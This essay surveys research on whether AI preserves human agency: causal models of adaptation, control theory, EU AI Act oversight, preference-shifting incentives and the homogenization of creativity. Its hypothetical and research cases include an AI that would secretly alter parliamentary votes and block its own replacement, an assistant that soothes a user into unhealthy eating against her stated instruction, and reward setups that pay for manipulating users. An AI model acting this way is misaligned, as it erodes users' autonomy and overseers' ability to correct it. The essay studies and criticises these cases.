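In their example, Mr Jones owns a lawn and a sprinkler. He has degrees of freedom because he can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off. His choice may have causes and be predictable, but there must be some sense in which it could go either way. He has influence because the sprinkler affects how green the grass becomes. Most importantly, he adapts. He waters the lawn because watering makes it green, and he probably wouldn't bother if the grass didn't need water.

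MacDermott and colleagues represent adaptation with a two-layer causal diagram. The lower layer contains events, with an arrow from the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The upper layer contains the rules that govern those events. Mr Jones's watering policy governs the sprinkler, and the way grass responds to water governs its greenness. An arrow runs from the grass's rule to Mr Jones's policy, because a change in how the grass responds to water could change how he waters it. An experimenter could test for this arrow by laying turf that needs less water and seeing whether he waters less. Watching him water the same lawn every day would not reveal it.

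Anna has two options for each file, and her signature influences who gets a loan, but she does not adapt. If the bank replaced its system with one that refused everyone over sixty, she would keep signing. Carla would notice and start blocking decisions. The auditor's planted errors, like the new turf, test whether someone adapts.

All three features come in degrees. A thermostat can vary only its heat output, while most people can choose among many actions. Adaptation varies in speed and in how many kinds of change it covers. An electorate that replaces its government every five years does adapt, but perhaps too slowly to correct an AI system that rewrites its own policies every week.

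In this account, agency also depends on the "frame", the variables someone has chosen to include in the model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model of sprinklers and grass, but he could still walk around his garden. Similarly, the residents of the well-kept country have plenty of agency in a model of their households but none in a model of the national budget.

Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who introduce the series that includes this account, hope that a theory of agency will help detect when people are losing their agency. Measures of influence, such as empowerment, an information-theoretic quantity, are meant to quantify part of this. But adapting well does not show that a person's goals are her own. In the country of gardeners, where the system has made everyone love gardens, residents would plant different flowers if the soil changed, so they adapt well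 even though the system shaped their goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a further layer of the diagram could represent people's preferences about their own preferences, but they do not develop the idea.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get the things they want, such as food, shelter and friendship, whereas writers who warn of "loss of control" usually mean that people could lose control of AI systems. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Faster-than-light travel doesn't meet this definition because nobody can plausibly attain it, and winning the lottery doesn't because an honest player can't do it reliably. People who want the sun to rise don't control the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

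Excluding foregone conclusions matters most for agency. Residents of the well-kept country want to be healthy, and they are. But the system would have looked after their health whatever they wanted, so they have no control over it. Asking residents in a survey only whether they had what they wanted would not reveal this.

Chin and colleagues think control has four aspects. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can try another road, book a later flight or cancel the trip, but one who cannot give up his original route may lose the whole holiday. Control also requires a working control loop, which repeatedly senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes. A truck driver's loop can fail because the sun blinds him, he is drunk, or his brakes give out.

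The loop works only if it has enough capacity to handle changes in its environment. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from the cybernetics researcher Ashby. A heater that can handle an ordinary winter but not a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat checks the temperature too rarely. The last aspect is goal alignment, which requires the parts of a system to serve the goals of the whole. A delivery company loses control of a delivery if the driver steals the parcels, even though the driver still controls where they go.

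People can have control in this sense without making every decision. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company controls its trucks without steering them. Control can also fail at a low level and survive at a higher one. The iceberg ruptured five of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments. If it had ruptured only four, the crew would have lost those compartments but could have kept the ship afloat and probably reached New York. Chin and colleagues therefore always ask who is in control and at what level.

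A critic could object that this definition lets people regain control by wanting less. A prisoner whose only goal is to do fifty push-ups a day sets that goal and reliably achieves it. Chin and colleagues have a partial answer, because they distinguish control of a particular goal from being in control generally, which implies being able to set goals freely, and the prisoner controls little besides his push-ups. The country of gardeners is harder for them to answer. Its residents ask for gardens that nobody would otherwise have built, and they get them. Chin and colleagues state that control implies nothing about whether a goal is good, so their definition seems to count the gardeners as in control, even though the system chose what they love.

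### Losing control to nobody

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control simply because AI disrupts the arrangements they rely on to achieve their goals, even if AI gains none.

Suppose a court can check 50 pieces of evidence a week and receives 40. AI then makes forgery so easy that the court receives 400. It can no longer reliably tell true claims from false ones, even though no AI system has acquired the power to decide cases. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the environment has become more varied and the court lacks the capacity to match it. They say courts and scientific journals already face milder versions of this problem, because fakes and poor papers take little effort to produce and a lot to check.

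A company can also weaken its own capacity. The payments firm Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and the firm cut back on hiring. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. The company lost some control over the quality of its service without that control passing to the assistant.

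Many organisations could lose control at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the large language models that businesses used through programming interfaces in late 2025. A fault at one supplier could stop work at thousands of firms without making anyone more powerful.

These examples show that people can lose control without a takeover, but not that the losses are existential. Klarna could hire people again, and a court can change its rules of evidence. Chin and colleagues use "loss of control" so broadly that it includes missing a train, and they accept that such losses happen all the time. They care most about whether people can recover. Whether many small losses could add up to a permanent one across a whole society is a separate question.

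### When the AI would have done the same anyway

A simple test of whether something caused a result is whether the result would have happened without it. This test fails when there is a backup. Suppose a town council votes to build a flood barrier, but an AI system that manages the region's infrastructure would have ordered the same barrier the next day. The town would have got its barrier without the vote, yet the vote still caused it to be built. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination, or pre-emption when one cause acts before the other can.

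Whether the council has agency here depends on how the system would have responded to other votes. The system might build the barrier if the council fails to decide, but obey a vote against it. In that case the council could have prevented the barrier, so it had control even though a vote in favour and no vote at all led to the same result. Alternatively, the system might build the barrier whatever the council decides, in which case the vote has no effect on whether it is built. Comparing a vote in favour with no vote cannot distinguish these cases. A better test is whether any choice the council might have made would have led to a different result.

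The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a harder kind of case to argue that people can be morally responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. In a typical version, a man decides for his own reasons to shoot somebody. Unknown to him, a scientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. The device never operates, and the man seems just as guilty as he would have been without it.

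Suppose an AI system would secretly alter the count if a vote in parliament ever went against the system's plans. For forty years, every vote happens to suit the system, so it never interferes as members debate, persuade one another and pass laws. By Baum and Laux's definitions, parliament is in the loop and the system is on the loop, in the same position as Carla.

This parliament's own reasoning produced every law, so someone who agrees with Frankfurt could say it has all the agency worth wanting. That is a good reply if the question is whether members deserve credit or blame, but a safety criterion also has to cover situations that have not come up yet. The first time parliament wants something the system opposes, it will lose, and nobody could predict this from forty years of voting records. Finding the problem beforehand would require inspecting the system or testing it with a vote it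 opposes.

How much this matters depends on how often the system would step in. If it would block only an unprovoked nuclear attack, parliament stays causally relevant to everything else, and many people would welcome the safeguard. If it would block any attempt to replace the system, parliament has lost the most important means of correcting its mistakes.

### One vote among ten thousand

Suppose 10,001 people vote on whether to close a road to traffic, with 6,000 in favour and 4,001 against. The voters may have made a difference even though the result would have been the same if any one of them had stayed at home. If 1,000 supporters had switched sides, the road would have stayed open, so each supporter was 999 other switches away from having the deciding vote.

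Before the count, each voter also has some chance of deciding the result, which happens if the other 10,000 voters split evenly. If each of them independently has a 50% chance of supporting the closure, the probability of an even split is about 0.8%. At 51%, it falls to about 0.1%, and at 55% it is practically zero.

An ordinary voter has a small share in a group that decides whether the road stays open. A resident of the well-kept country has an equal share in the vote, but the system there records the result and follows its own plan, so no number of switched votes would keep the road open. AI could therefore take away citizens' collective influence over outcomes, even if each citizen already has almost no causal relevance alone.

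A single voter's small influence is a reason to test causal relevance for groups as well as individuals. The criterion can still be met if people can combine their influence, for example by persuading 999 neighbours.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* is a legal attempt to keep people in a position to intervene. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices.

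Article 14 does not generally require a person to be a necessary step. According to a non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override a system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. Ben and Carla fit this description better than Anna does. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Here Article 14 puts people in the loop by requiring at least two competent people to verify critical decisions, except in certain law-enforcement and border-control cases.

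Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to change a result. This is sensible, because a quota of overruled decisions would force Carla to overrule good ones. But it makes compliance hard to verify from records, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when oversight has made a system "safe enough". Regulators could learn more by planting errors, as the auditor did, than by counting signatures.

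Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Article 22 concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and many readers take it to mean that a person must be in the loop. On that reading, Anna's signature might be enough, even though it protects no applicant. The EU's Court of Justice made such a signature harder to rely on when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run arrangement under Article 14, with a prepared person on the loop, may protect people better than having someone only formally in the loop.

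Even so, Anna's bank shows a weakness in the wording of Article 14. The article concerns how developers design a system, so a bank could buy one with excellent controls and give it to an officer who never uses them. Baum and Laux interpret "effectively overseen" as requiring someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and step in, which would rule Anna out. Whether a system meets the agency criterion also depends on who oversees it. Carla works for the bank, and her ability to stop a decision gives applicants some protection but no say in how the bank lends. Every high-risk system in Europe could have an overseer as good as Carla, and most people would still have no influence over what those systems are for.

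## Can an AI that does what people ask still weaken their ability to revise their purposes?

After years of working with her bank's system, Carla, the careful loan officer, could come to share its standards, as the intensive-care clinician did, even if the system followed every instruction she gave it. Intent alignment doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't depend on where people's wants came from.

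In 2023, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argued that AI systems aligned only to human intent would reduce people's control over the world, even if the systems never sought power for themselves. A revised version of the argument appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position* (2024).

### Wants have causes

Mitelut and colleagues start their argument from two diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The first shows what they see as the usual approach to AI safety, in which designers try to match the AI's goals to human intent and prevent deliberate misuse. In this diagram, people evaluate what the AI does, but no arrow leads into their evaluation, as if nothing influenced what they want.

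The second diagram adds arrows to show that biology and society shape what people want, and so does an AI that advises them. This creates a loop. For example, an AI that recommends holidays learns from the ones its user enjoys, and its recommendations affect what she comes to enjoy.

A loop like this need not be harmful, since friends also influence each other's tastes. Mitelut and colleagues reach their conclusion by adding two claims. The first is that people have no reliable defence. People evolved to rely on feeling in control because the feeling usually accompanied actual control. An AI that could predict and steer people might take away their control while leaving the feeling intact.

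The second claim is that human values are flexible, so an AI serving several of them will tend to favour the easiest to satisfy. Someone who wants both to compose symphonies and to watch football is easier to please if she comes to care mainly about football. She ends up with fewer aims, and the AI serves them all well. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that agency would be lost by design.

The 2023 paper calls this outcome guaranteed, which is more than its premises support. The loop gives an AI a way to narrow people's aims, but whether the AI does so depends on how much influence it has and whether narrowing those aims increases its reward. The 2023 paper also holds that agency needs to be a separate objective, whereas the later *Position* claims only that it "may need to be separated".

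### A separate score for agency

Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should score each possible action twice, once for how well it fits people's intent and once for its effect on their future agency. For the second score, take a person with k possible goals, g₁ to gₖ. Write f(gᵢ, t) for the contribution that goal i makes to her agency at time t. Her total agency, F, is the sum of these contributions:

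Fₜ = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(gₖ, t)

After the AI takes an action a, each goal has a new contribution, f(gᵢ, t+1). Simply adding these up would let a gain in one goal hide a loss in another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore multiply each new contribution by a factor Uᵢ(a), which is 1 if the contribution has stayed the same or risen, and a penalty ζᵢ if it has fallen:

K′(Fₜ, a) = U₁(a) × f(g₁, t+1) + … + Uₖ(a) × f(gₖ, t+1)

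The designer chooses the penalty, and setting it to minus infinity forbids any loss. A version for society, K_w, adds up the same terms for everyone the action affects.

The first score is E_AI(H(a), I). Here I is what people intend, H(a) is how they would evaluate action a, and E_AI is the AI's estimate of how well the action serves their intent. A purely intent-aligned AI picks the action with the highest first score. An agency-preserving AI picks the action with the highest value of

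E_AI(H(a), I) + K_w(Fₜ, a).

(Mitelut and colleagues write this as a minimisation, but they describe both parts as things to increase.)

Suppose a person's three goals contribute 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 10. One action would raise the first to 9 and cut the others to 1 each. The plain total rises to 11, so the action looks like an improvement. If each goal that loses ground counts as −5 instead, the score is 9 − 5 − 5 = −1, and the AI has a strong reason to do something else.

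As written, however, the formula penalises destroying a goal less than damaging it. If the action eliminated the second and third goals, their new contributions would be 0. Since −5 × 0 is 0, the score would be 9. Penalising the size of each loss would fix this.

A harder problem is that people drop goals themselves. If a student gives up the violin to study medicine, her score falls whether she thought about it for a year or her music app quietly stopped showing her concerts. The formula measures how many aims remain open to her, but the agency criterion also depends on whether she revised them for reasons she could examine.

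Mitelut and colleagues admit that computing agency would be difficult, and they limit their analysis to goals aimed at well-being. They also think that AI systems, not people, must increasingly do the scoring, because people's own judgment may be compromised. This follows from their argument, but an AI that used a mistaken measure of agency could then discount the complaints of the people who noticed the error.

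### Four actions and a small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. The actions have different chances of producing a reward but the same long-run reward, so no way of choosing among them is better than any other. For example, one might give a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and another a reward of 2 half the time. The value of each action also drifts at random, to represent the gradual changes in any life.

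The simulated agents use temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects its estimates a little after each result. In its simplest form, the rule is

V(a) ← V(a) + α × [r − V(a)],

where V(a) is the estimated value of action a, r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 5, the reward is 9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.4.

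An AI recommends to a person whichever action it calculates to be best, and each recommendation slightly changes the actions' values. In one simulation, the AI's influence was only 1/200 as large as the random fluctuations. Yet over 10,000 steps, the person became more and more likely to choose a single action, and almost all her reward came from it. Much the same happened when the AI worked from a fixed record of her original values. The AI had no hidden aims and knew her values perfectly. Her total reward was also much larger than without the AI, so a designer who checked only her satisfaction would have called the system a success.

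Such a small nudge could matter partly because random changes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If the values follow a random walk, their typical drift after T steps is √T times the size of one step, or 100 step sizes after 10,000 steps. Over the same period, nudges of 1/200 of a step that always favour one action would add up to 50 step sizes. But random drift would also put one of the four actions ahead, so a comparison with runs without the AI is more informative than the final values alone.

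The simulations show that perfect knowledge of someone's values is not enough to preserve her options. Mitelut and colleagues call the simulations relatively trivial, and the results don't establish that real AI systems will narrow people's aims. The researchers built the nudge into the model and included nothing to oppose it, such as boredom, friends or a second adviser. The model also doesn't separate how rewarding an action is from how much the person cares about it, so it can't distinguish a loss of agency from a sensible response to changed circumstances, such as a commuter cycling more because the council built a safe path.

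Nobody has good estimates of how strongly AI agents influence people's preferences in real life. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls their ability to reshape those preferences "only poorly understood".

### When it pays to change people

The simulations assume that the AI influences people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask when training would reward an AI for this influence. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes actions, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Their version adds a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same step can receive a different score when θ changes.

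In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, it breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third. Converting Bob is then the best policy, although he would have objected at the start.

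Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without changing the person, then making the change is optimal over a long enough period. This qualifies Mitelut and colleagues' conclusion, because training favours changing people when their new selves would be sufficiently easier to please, but doesn't necessarily do so otherwise.

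Making the AI more short-sighted doesn't fully solve the problem. An AI that considers only the next click will always choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust that clickbait destroys. An AI that looked further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, but it would also find slow manipulation worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation an AI should serve when a person changes. All eight have weaknesses:

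| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards anything that wins her approval by then |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold her to old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have been without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
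| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her preferences to develop as they would have | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Often allows only doing nothing |

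Some of these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Chatbots are commonly trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is close to optimising final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

Optimizing for initial reward can trap people in a life they hate, even though it looks safest because the AI gains nothing directly from changing how people will score it later. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

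Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets an AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the AI must do nothing.

### Don't people already want to keep their agency?

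One objection to treating agency as a separate objective is that people value making up their own minds, so an AI that learned what they wanted would learn that too. On this view, a system that manipulated its users would have misunderstood them, and the solution would be better intent alignment.

The survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users. Some worried about bias, while others wanted to make their own decisions. An AI that followed stated preferences might protect only the people who thought to say they didn't want to be influenced.

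Mitelut and colleagues reply that an AI can learn that people value agency without giving that value priority. If it weighs agency against comfort, speed and entertainment, it may trade away a little agency many times. People's wish for agency is also as changeable as any other, so an AI could satisfy them by weakening that wish, as could happen in the country of gardeners.

This reply is strong against an AI that tries to satisfy whatever people want at the time, but weaker against one that people have told in advance never to change their minds by methods they would reject. That AI would be following their intent and would gain nothing by later making them indifferent to manipulation. The objection therefore succeeds if "what people want" includes rules about how their wants may change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't state such rules directly, because its reward functions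 score events, not changes from one reward function to another.

A separate score would not avoid the difficulty either, because somebody has to decide which changes count as losses of agency, and this requires a way to tell legitimate revision from manipulation.

### Learning to love jazz

Comparing a person's preferences before and after a change is not enough to tell the two apart. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI's influence on Bob can seem desirable under a different story with the same numbers. Bob might instead be illiterate and hate reading lessons, but love books once he learned to read. His scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy case, but most people would be glad that somebody taught him.

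Ammann looks for the difference in how the change comes about. The argument appears in the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and at greater length in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens carefully for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but only Daniel directed the change and could have stopped it at any point.

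Finley's case is harder. A recommender system shows Finley video after video praising jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for jazz either, and the company designed the system to make money. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and offers self-determination only as a starting point.

Ammann concludes from these cases that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. The second duty is easy to forget. An assistant that treated Daniel's boredom at the concert as his settled taste would never have helped him find out what he was missing. If AI systems did this to a whole society, they could contribute to lock-in.

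Daniel's old values give him little reason to spend weeks on jazz, and he doesn't yet have the new ones. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard explains how a change like his can be rational. She argues that people can act on a partial grasp of a value they hope to understand better, so Daniel can have a good reason to try to love jazz before he loves it. She calls reasons of this kind proleptic.

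Callard's account explains why an assistant should not require a user to approve now of everything she will later want. But not every legitimate change is aspiration. A man may lose his faith because of an argument he wishes he had never heard. An AI could also supply the first inkling of an aspiration by telling a user that she seems like someone who would enjoy teaching, and she might then spend years aspiring to something a company's AI suggested.

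### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a case that helps compare three possible tests of legitimate change. Alice has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food regularly and without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

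In a second version with the same beginning and end, Alice's blood tests improve, and she starts to wonder whether her strict diet does more harm than good. She asks the assistant for the best evidence on both sides, shows it to her doctor, and relaxes the diet for a month before deciding to drop it.

One test is whether Alice would have endorsed the change beforehand. This rules out the first version, as it should, and upholds her decision to bind herself against temptation. But the earlier Alice would have been just as horrified by the second outcome, so the test also stops her learning anything. The test works better if she endorses a method in advance instead of a result. For example, she could tell the assistant to refuse tonight's burger but to accept a new rule if she still wants that rule after a week and has seen the evidence.

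Asking Alice afterwards has the opposite fault, because she is content in both versions. The test improves if someone first tells her how the assistant changed her mind. She might well be angry to learn that it reassured her because reassurance earned higher ratings. But if it had also taught her not to mind being managed, she would still approve, just as a gardener might still love gardens after learning where that love came from.

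The third test is whether the process was open. Alice should know that the assistant is influencing her and why, and she should be able to hear the other side and to stop or turn back. In the first version, she never learned why the assistant kept reassuring her, while in the second she asked for the evidence and could have returned to the diet.

Openness has limits too. Some legitimate changes cannot be reversed, such as those that come with having a child. People also absorb values from friends and colleagues without noticing, and few would call all of this manipulation. If an assistant argued openly but far better than Alice, she could be free to disagree yet unable to find the flaw in its argument.

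Alice also can't tell from the conversation whether the process was open, because the assistant's reassurance might sound the same in both versions. A tester could check with a method like the planted errors at Carla's bank, by giving the assistant many invented users like Alice, some with improving blood tests and some with worsening ones. If it reassured them all equally, its advice would not depend on the facts that ought to matter. This would be good evidence of manipulation, or at least of bad advice, whatever the users thought of the advice.

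Openness is the best single test of the three because it directly measures whether people can examine their reasons for changing. The other two are useful checks if Alice endorses a method beforehand and judges the change afterwards with full information.

### Limits on influence

Recent work has begun to turn these tests into rules. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what developers should do when people's moral judgments shift between rounds of feedback. If people have thought further, it makes sense to give more weight to their later answers. If the answers are erratic, developers should use methods that are robust to noise. Developers therefore need to know why the answers changed before choosing a method.

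*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully, and feels that the result represents her own values. The first two conditions test the process, and the third tests whether she endorses the result afterwards. The third is weaker, because a successfully manipulated user would also feel that her new values were her own.

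Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the most detailed proposal, in *Constructive Alignment*. They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, and hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. In their framework, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. Mitelut and colleagues instead add agency to the AI's other objectives, so a large enough gain in satisfaction can outweigh a loss of agency unless the penalty for that loss is infinite.

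Kanwal and Tran describe five requirements:

- The AI should not create too much conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back.
- The AI should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third requirement compares the person with how she would have developed under some baseline. Write Δ(t) for the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline. The constraint is

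Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B,

where δ limits the shift at any one step and B is a total budget for influence. This would restrain an assistant that tried to transform Alice in a weekend, and the budget would also restrain one that took two years. But the two versions of Alice's story cover the same distance, so the constraint cannot tell soothing from learning. Because it compares averages, it could also miss an assistant that was equally likely to push her to either of two opposite extremes.

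The fourth requirement distinguishes the two versions better. Reassurance that left Alice with false beliefs about her health would violate it, but accurate evidence would not. However, the requirement covers only facts, so the assistant could talk Alice out of caring about her health while she still knew exactly what fast food does to her.

Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose, and state that these choices involve value judgments. A human tutor, for example, might be the right baseline for an educational AI. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because that person may need help to change them. If the company that sells the assistant makes these choices alone, Alice has no say in how far its product may change her.

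## Does AI leave people able to originate new ideas and new futures?

An assistant could leave Alice's wants unchanged and still determine which possibilities she considers. Suppose a town council asks an AI system what to do with a disused railway station, and the system suggests a market, a library, a clinic, a climbing centre or flats. Residents compare the costs, argue about who would benefit, and vote for the clinic. They may have chosen very well, but the vote didn't require anyone to originate an idea, as a resident would by proposing to run trains again.

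Choosing between options requires standards for comparing them. Originating a new option also requires noticing that something is missing and working out an alternative in enough detail for others to judge it. A society could keep the ability to choose and lose the ability to originate, because its people would still practise choosing every day and would see the results of bad choices, such as queues at a badly run clinic. They would not see what they had missed if no one thought of a possible use for a station.

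Each town may also have good reasons to rely on the system. Suppose 100 towns have empty stations, and each builds its own idea. If the ideas' quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, the best will score about 75. The system's ideas average 55, with the same standard deviation, but it gives every town the same five, and the best of those will score about 67. A town that builds that one does better than it could expect to do alone, but no town comes up with the idea worth 75, so the others can't copy it.

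### Better stories that are more alike

In this example, AI improves individual results while reducing variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar pattern in an experiment where 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with the option of using one, or up to five, short starting ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. They rated the stories of people offered one idea 5.4% higher for novelty than those of people who wrote alone, and the stories of people offered up to five 8.1% higher. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

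To measure variety, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and style. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea made stories 0.87 points more alike, and access to five made them 0.72 points more alike. These differences are small, although scores in the group without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

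Later work supports the finding but shows that it depends on how people use AI. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that people working with AI produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The effect is large, but with so few comparisons the plausible range is 0.40 to 1.33.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with 97 writers and drew the ideas from a varied set of AI personas. Stories written with AI were no more alike than those written without it. The sample was too small to rule out an increase in similarity of up to about half a point, but an increase as large as the one in the original experiment looks unlikely.

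Writers in both experiments received ready-made ideas. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) instead let half of their participants talk freely with a chatbot as they wrote. Of the participants, 200 wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Some were paid for originality and the rest for technical quality.

The chatbot's first full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with some version of "I woke up". People then edited the drafts heavily, which restored much of the variety. But in 19 of 28 embedding-based tests, the finished texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

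Paying people for originality restored some of the lost variety. In the camera trial, it made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, while the effect in the smaller story trial was not statistically significant. People paid for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. Some of the sameness in earlier experiments may therefore have arisen because participants had no reason to stand out. Less encouragingly, people with more experience of AI tended to copy more.

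### Do different models offer different ideas?

A town could consult several AI systems, but this helps only if they make different suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models from many companies mostly compared it to a river.

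Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

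Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and other metaphors included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. The answers were heavily concentrated, but neither study collected answers from people, many of whom might also choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they leave open whether one exists.

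The similarity may nevertheless be growing. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In one test, which asks for unusual uses of an object such as a shoe, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and have not yet checked whether the length or layout of the answers explains the trend, so newer models might simply be writing their lists in the same style.

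Users can get more variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a technique that pushes a model's answers away from its usual ones. It increased diversity by 85% to 167%, and most of the 16 people who tried the strong version said they would use it for several tasks. Both approaches help only people who suspect the usual answers leave something out.

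### The questions scientists pursue

Science is a better test of whether people can originate ideas than writing a short story, because scientists choose which questions to ask as well as how to answer them. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, then represented every paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. For each batch of papers, they measured the distance from its centre to the farthest paper.

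This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, whereas follow-up papers in a new field are typically densely linked. Hao and colleagues infer that AI currently leads scientists to converge on solutions to known problems more than it helps them pose new ones. The likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers away from questions such as how natural phenomena began.

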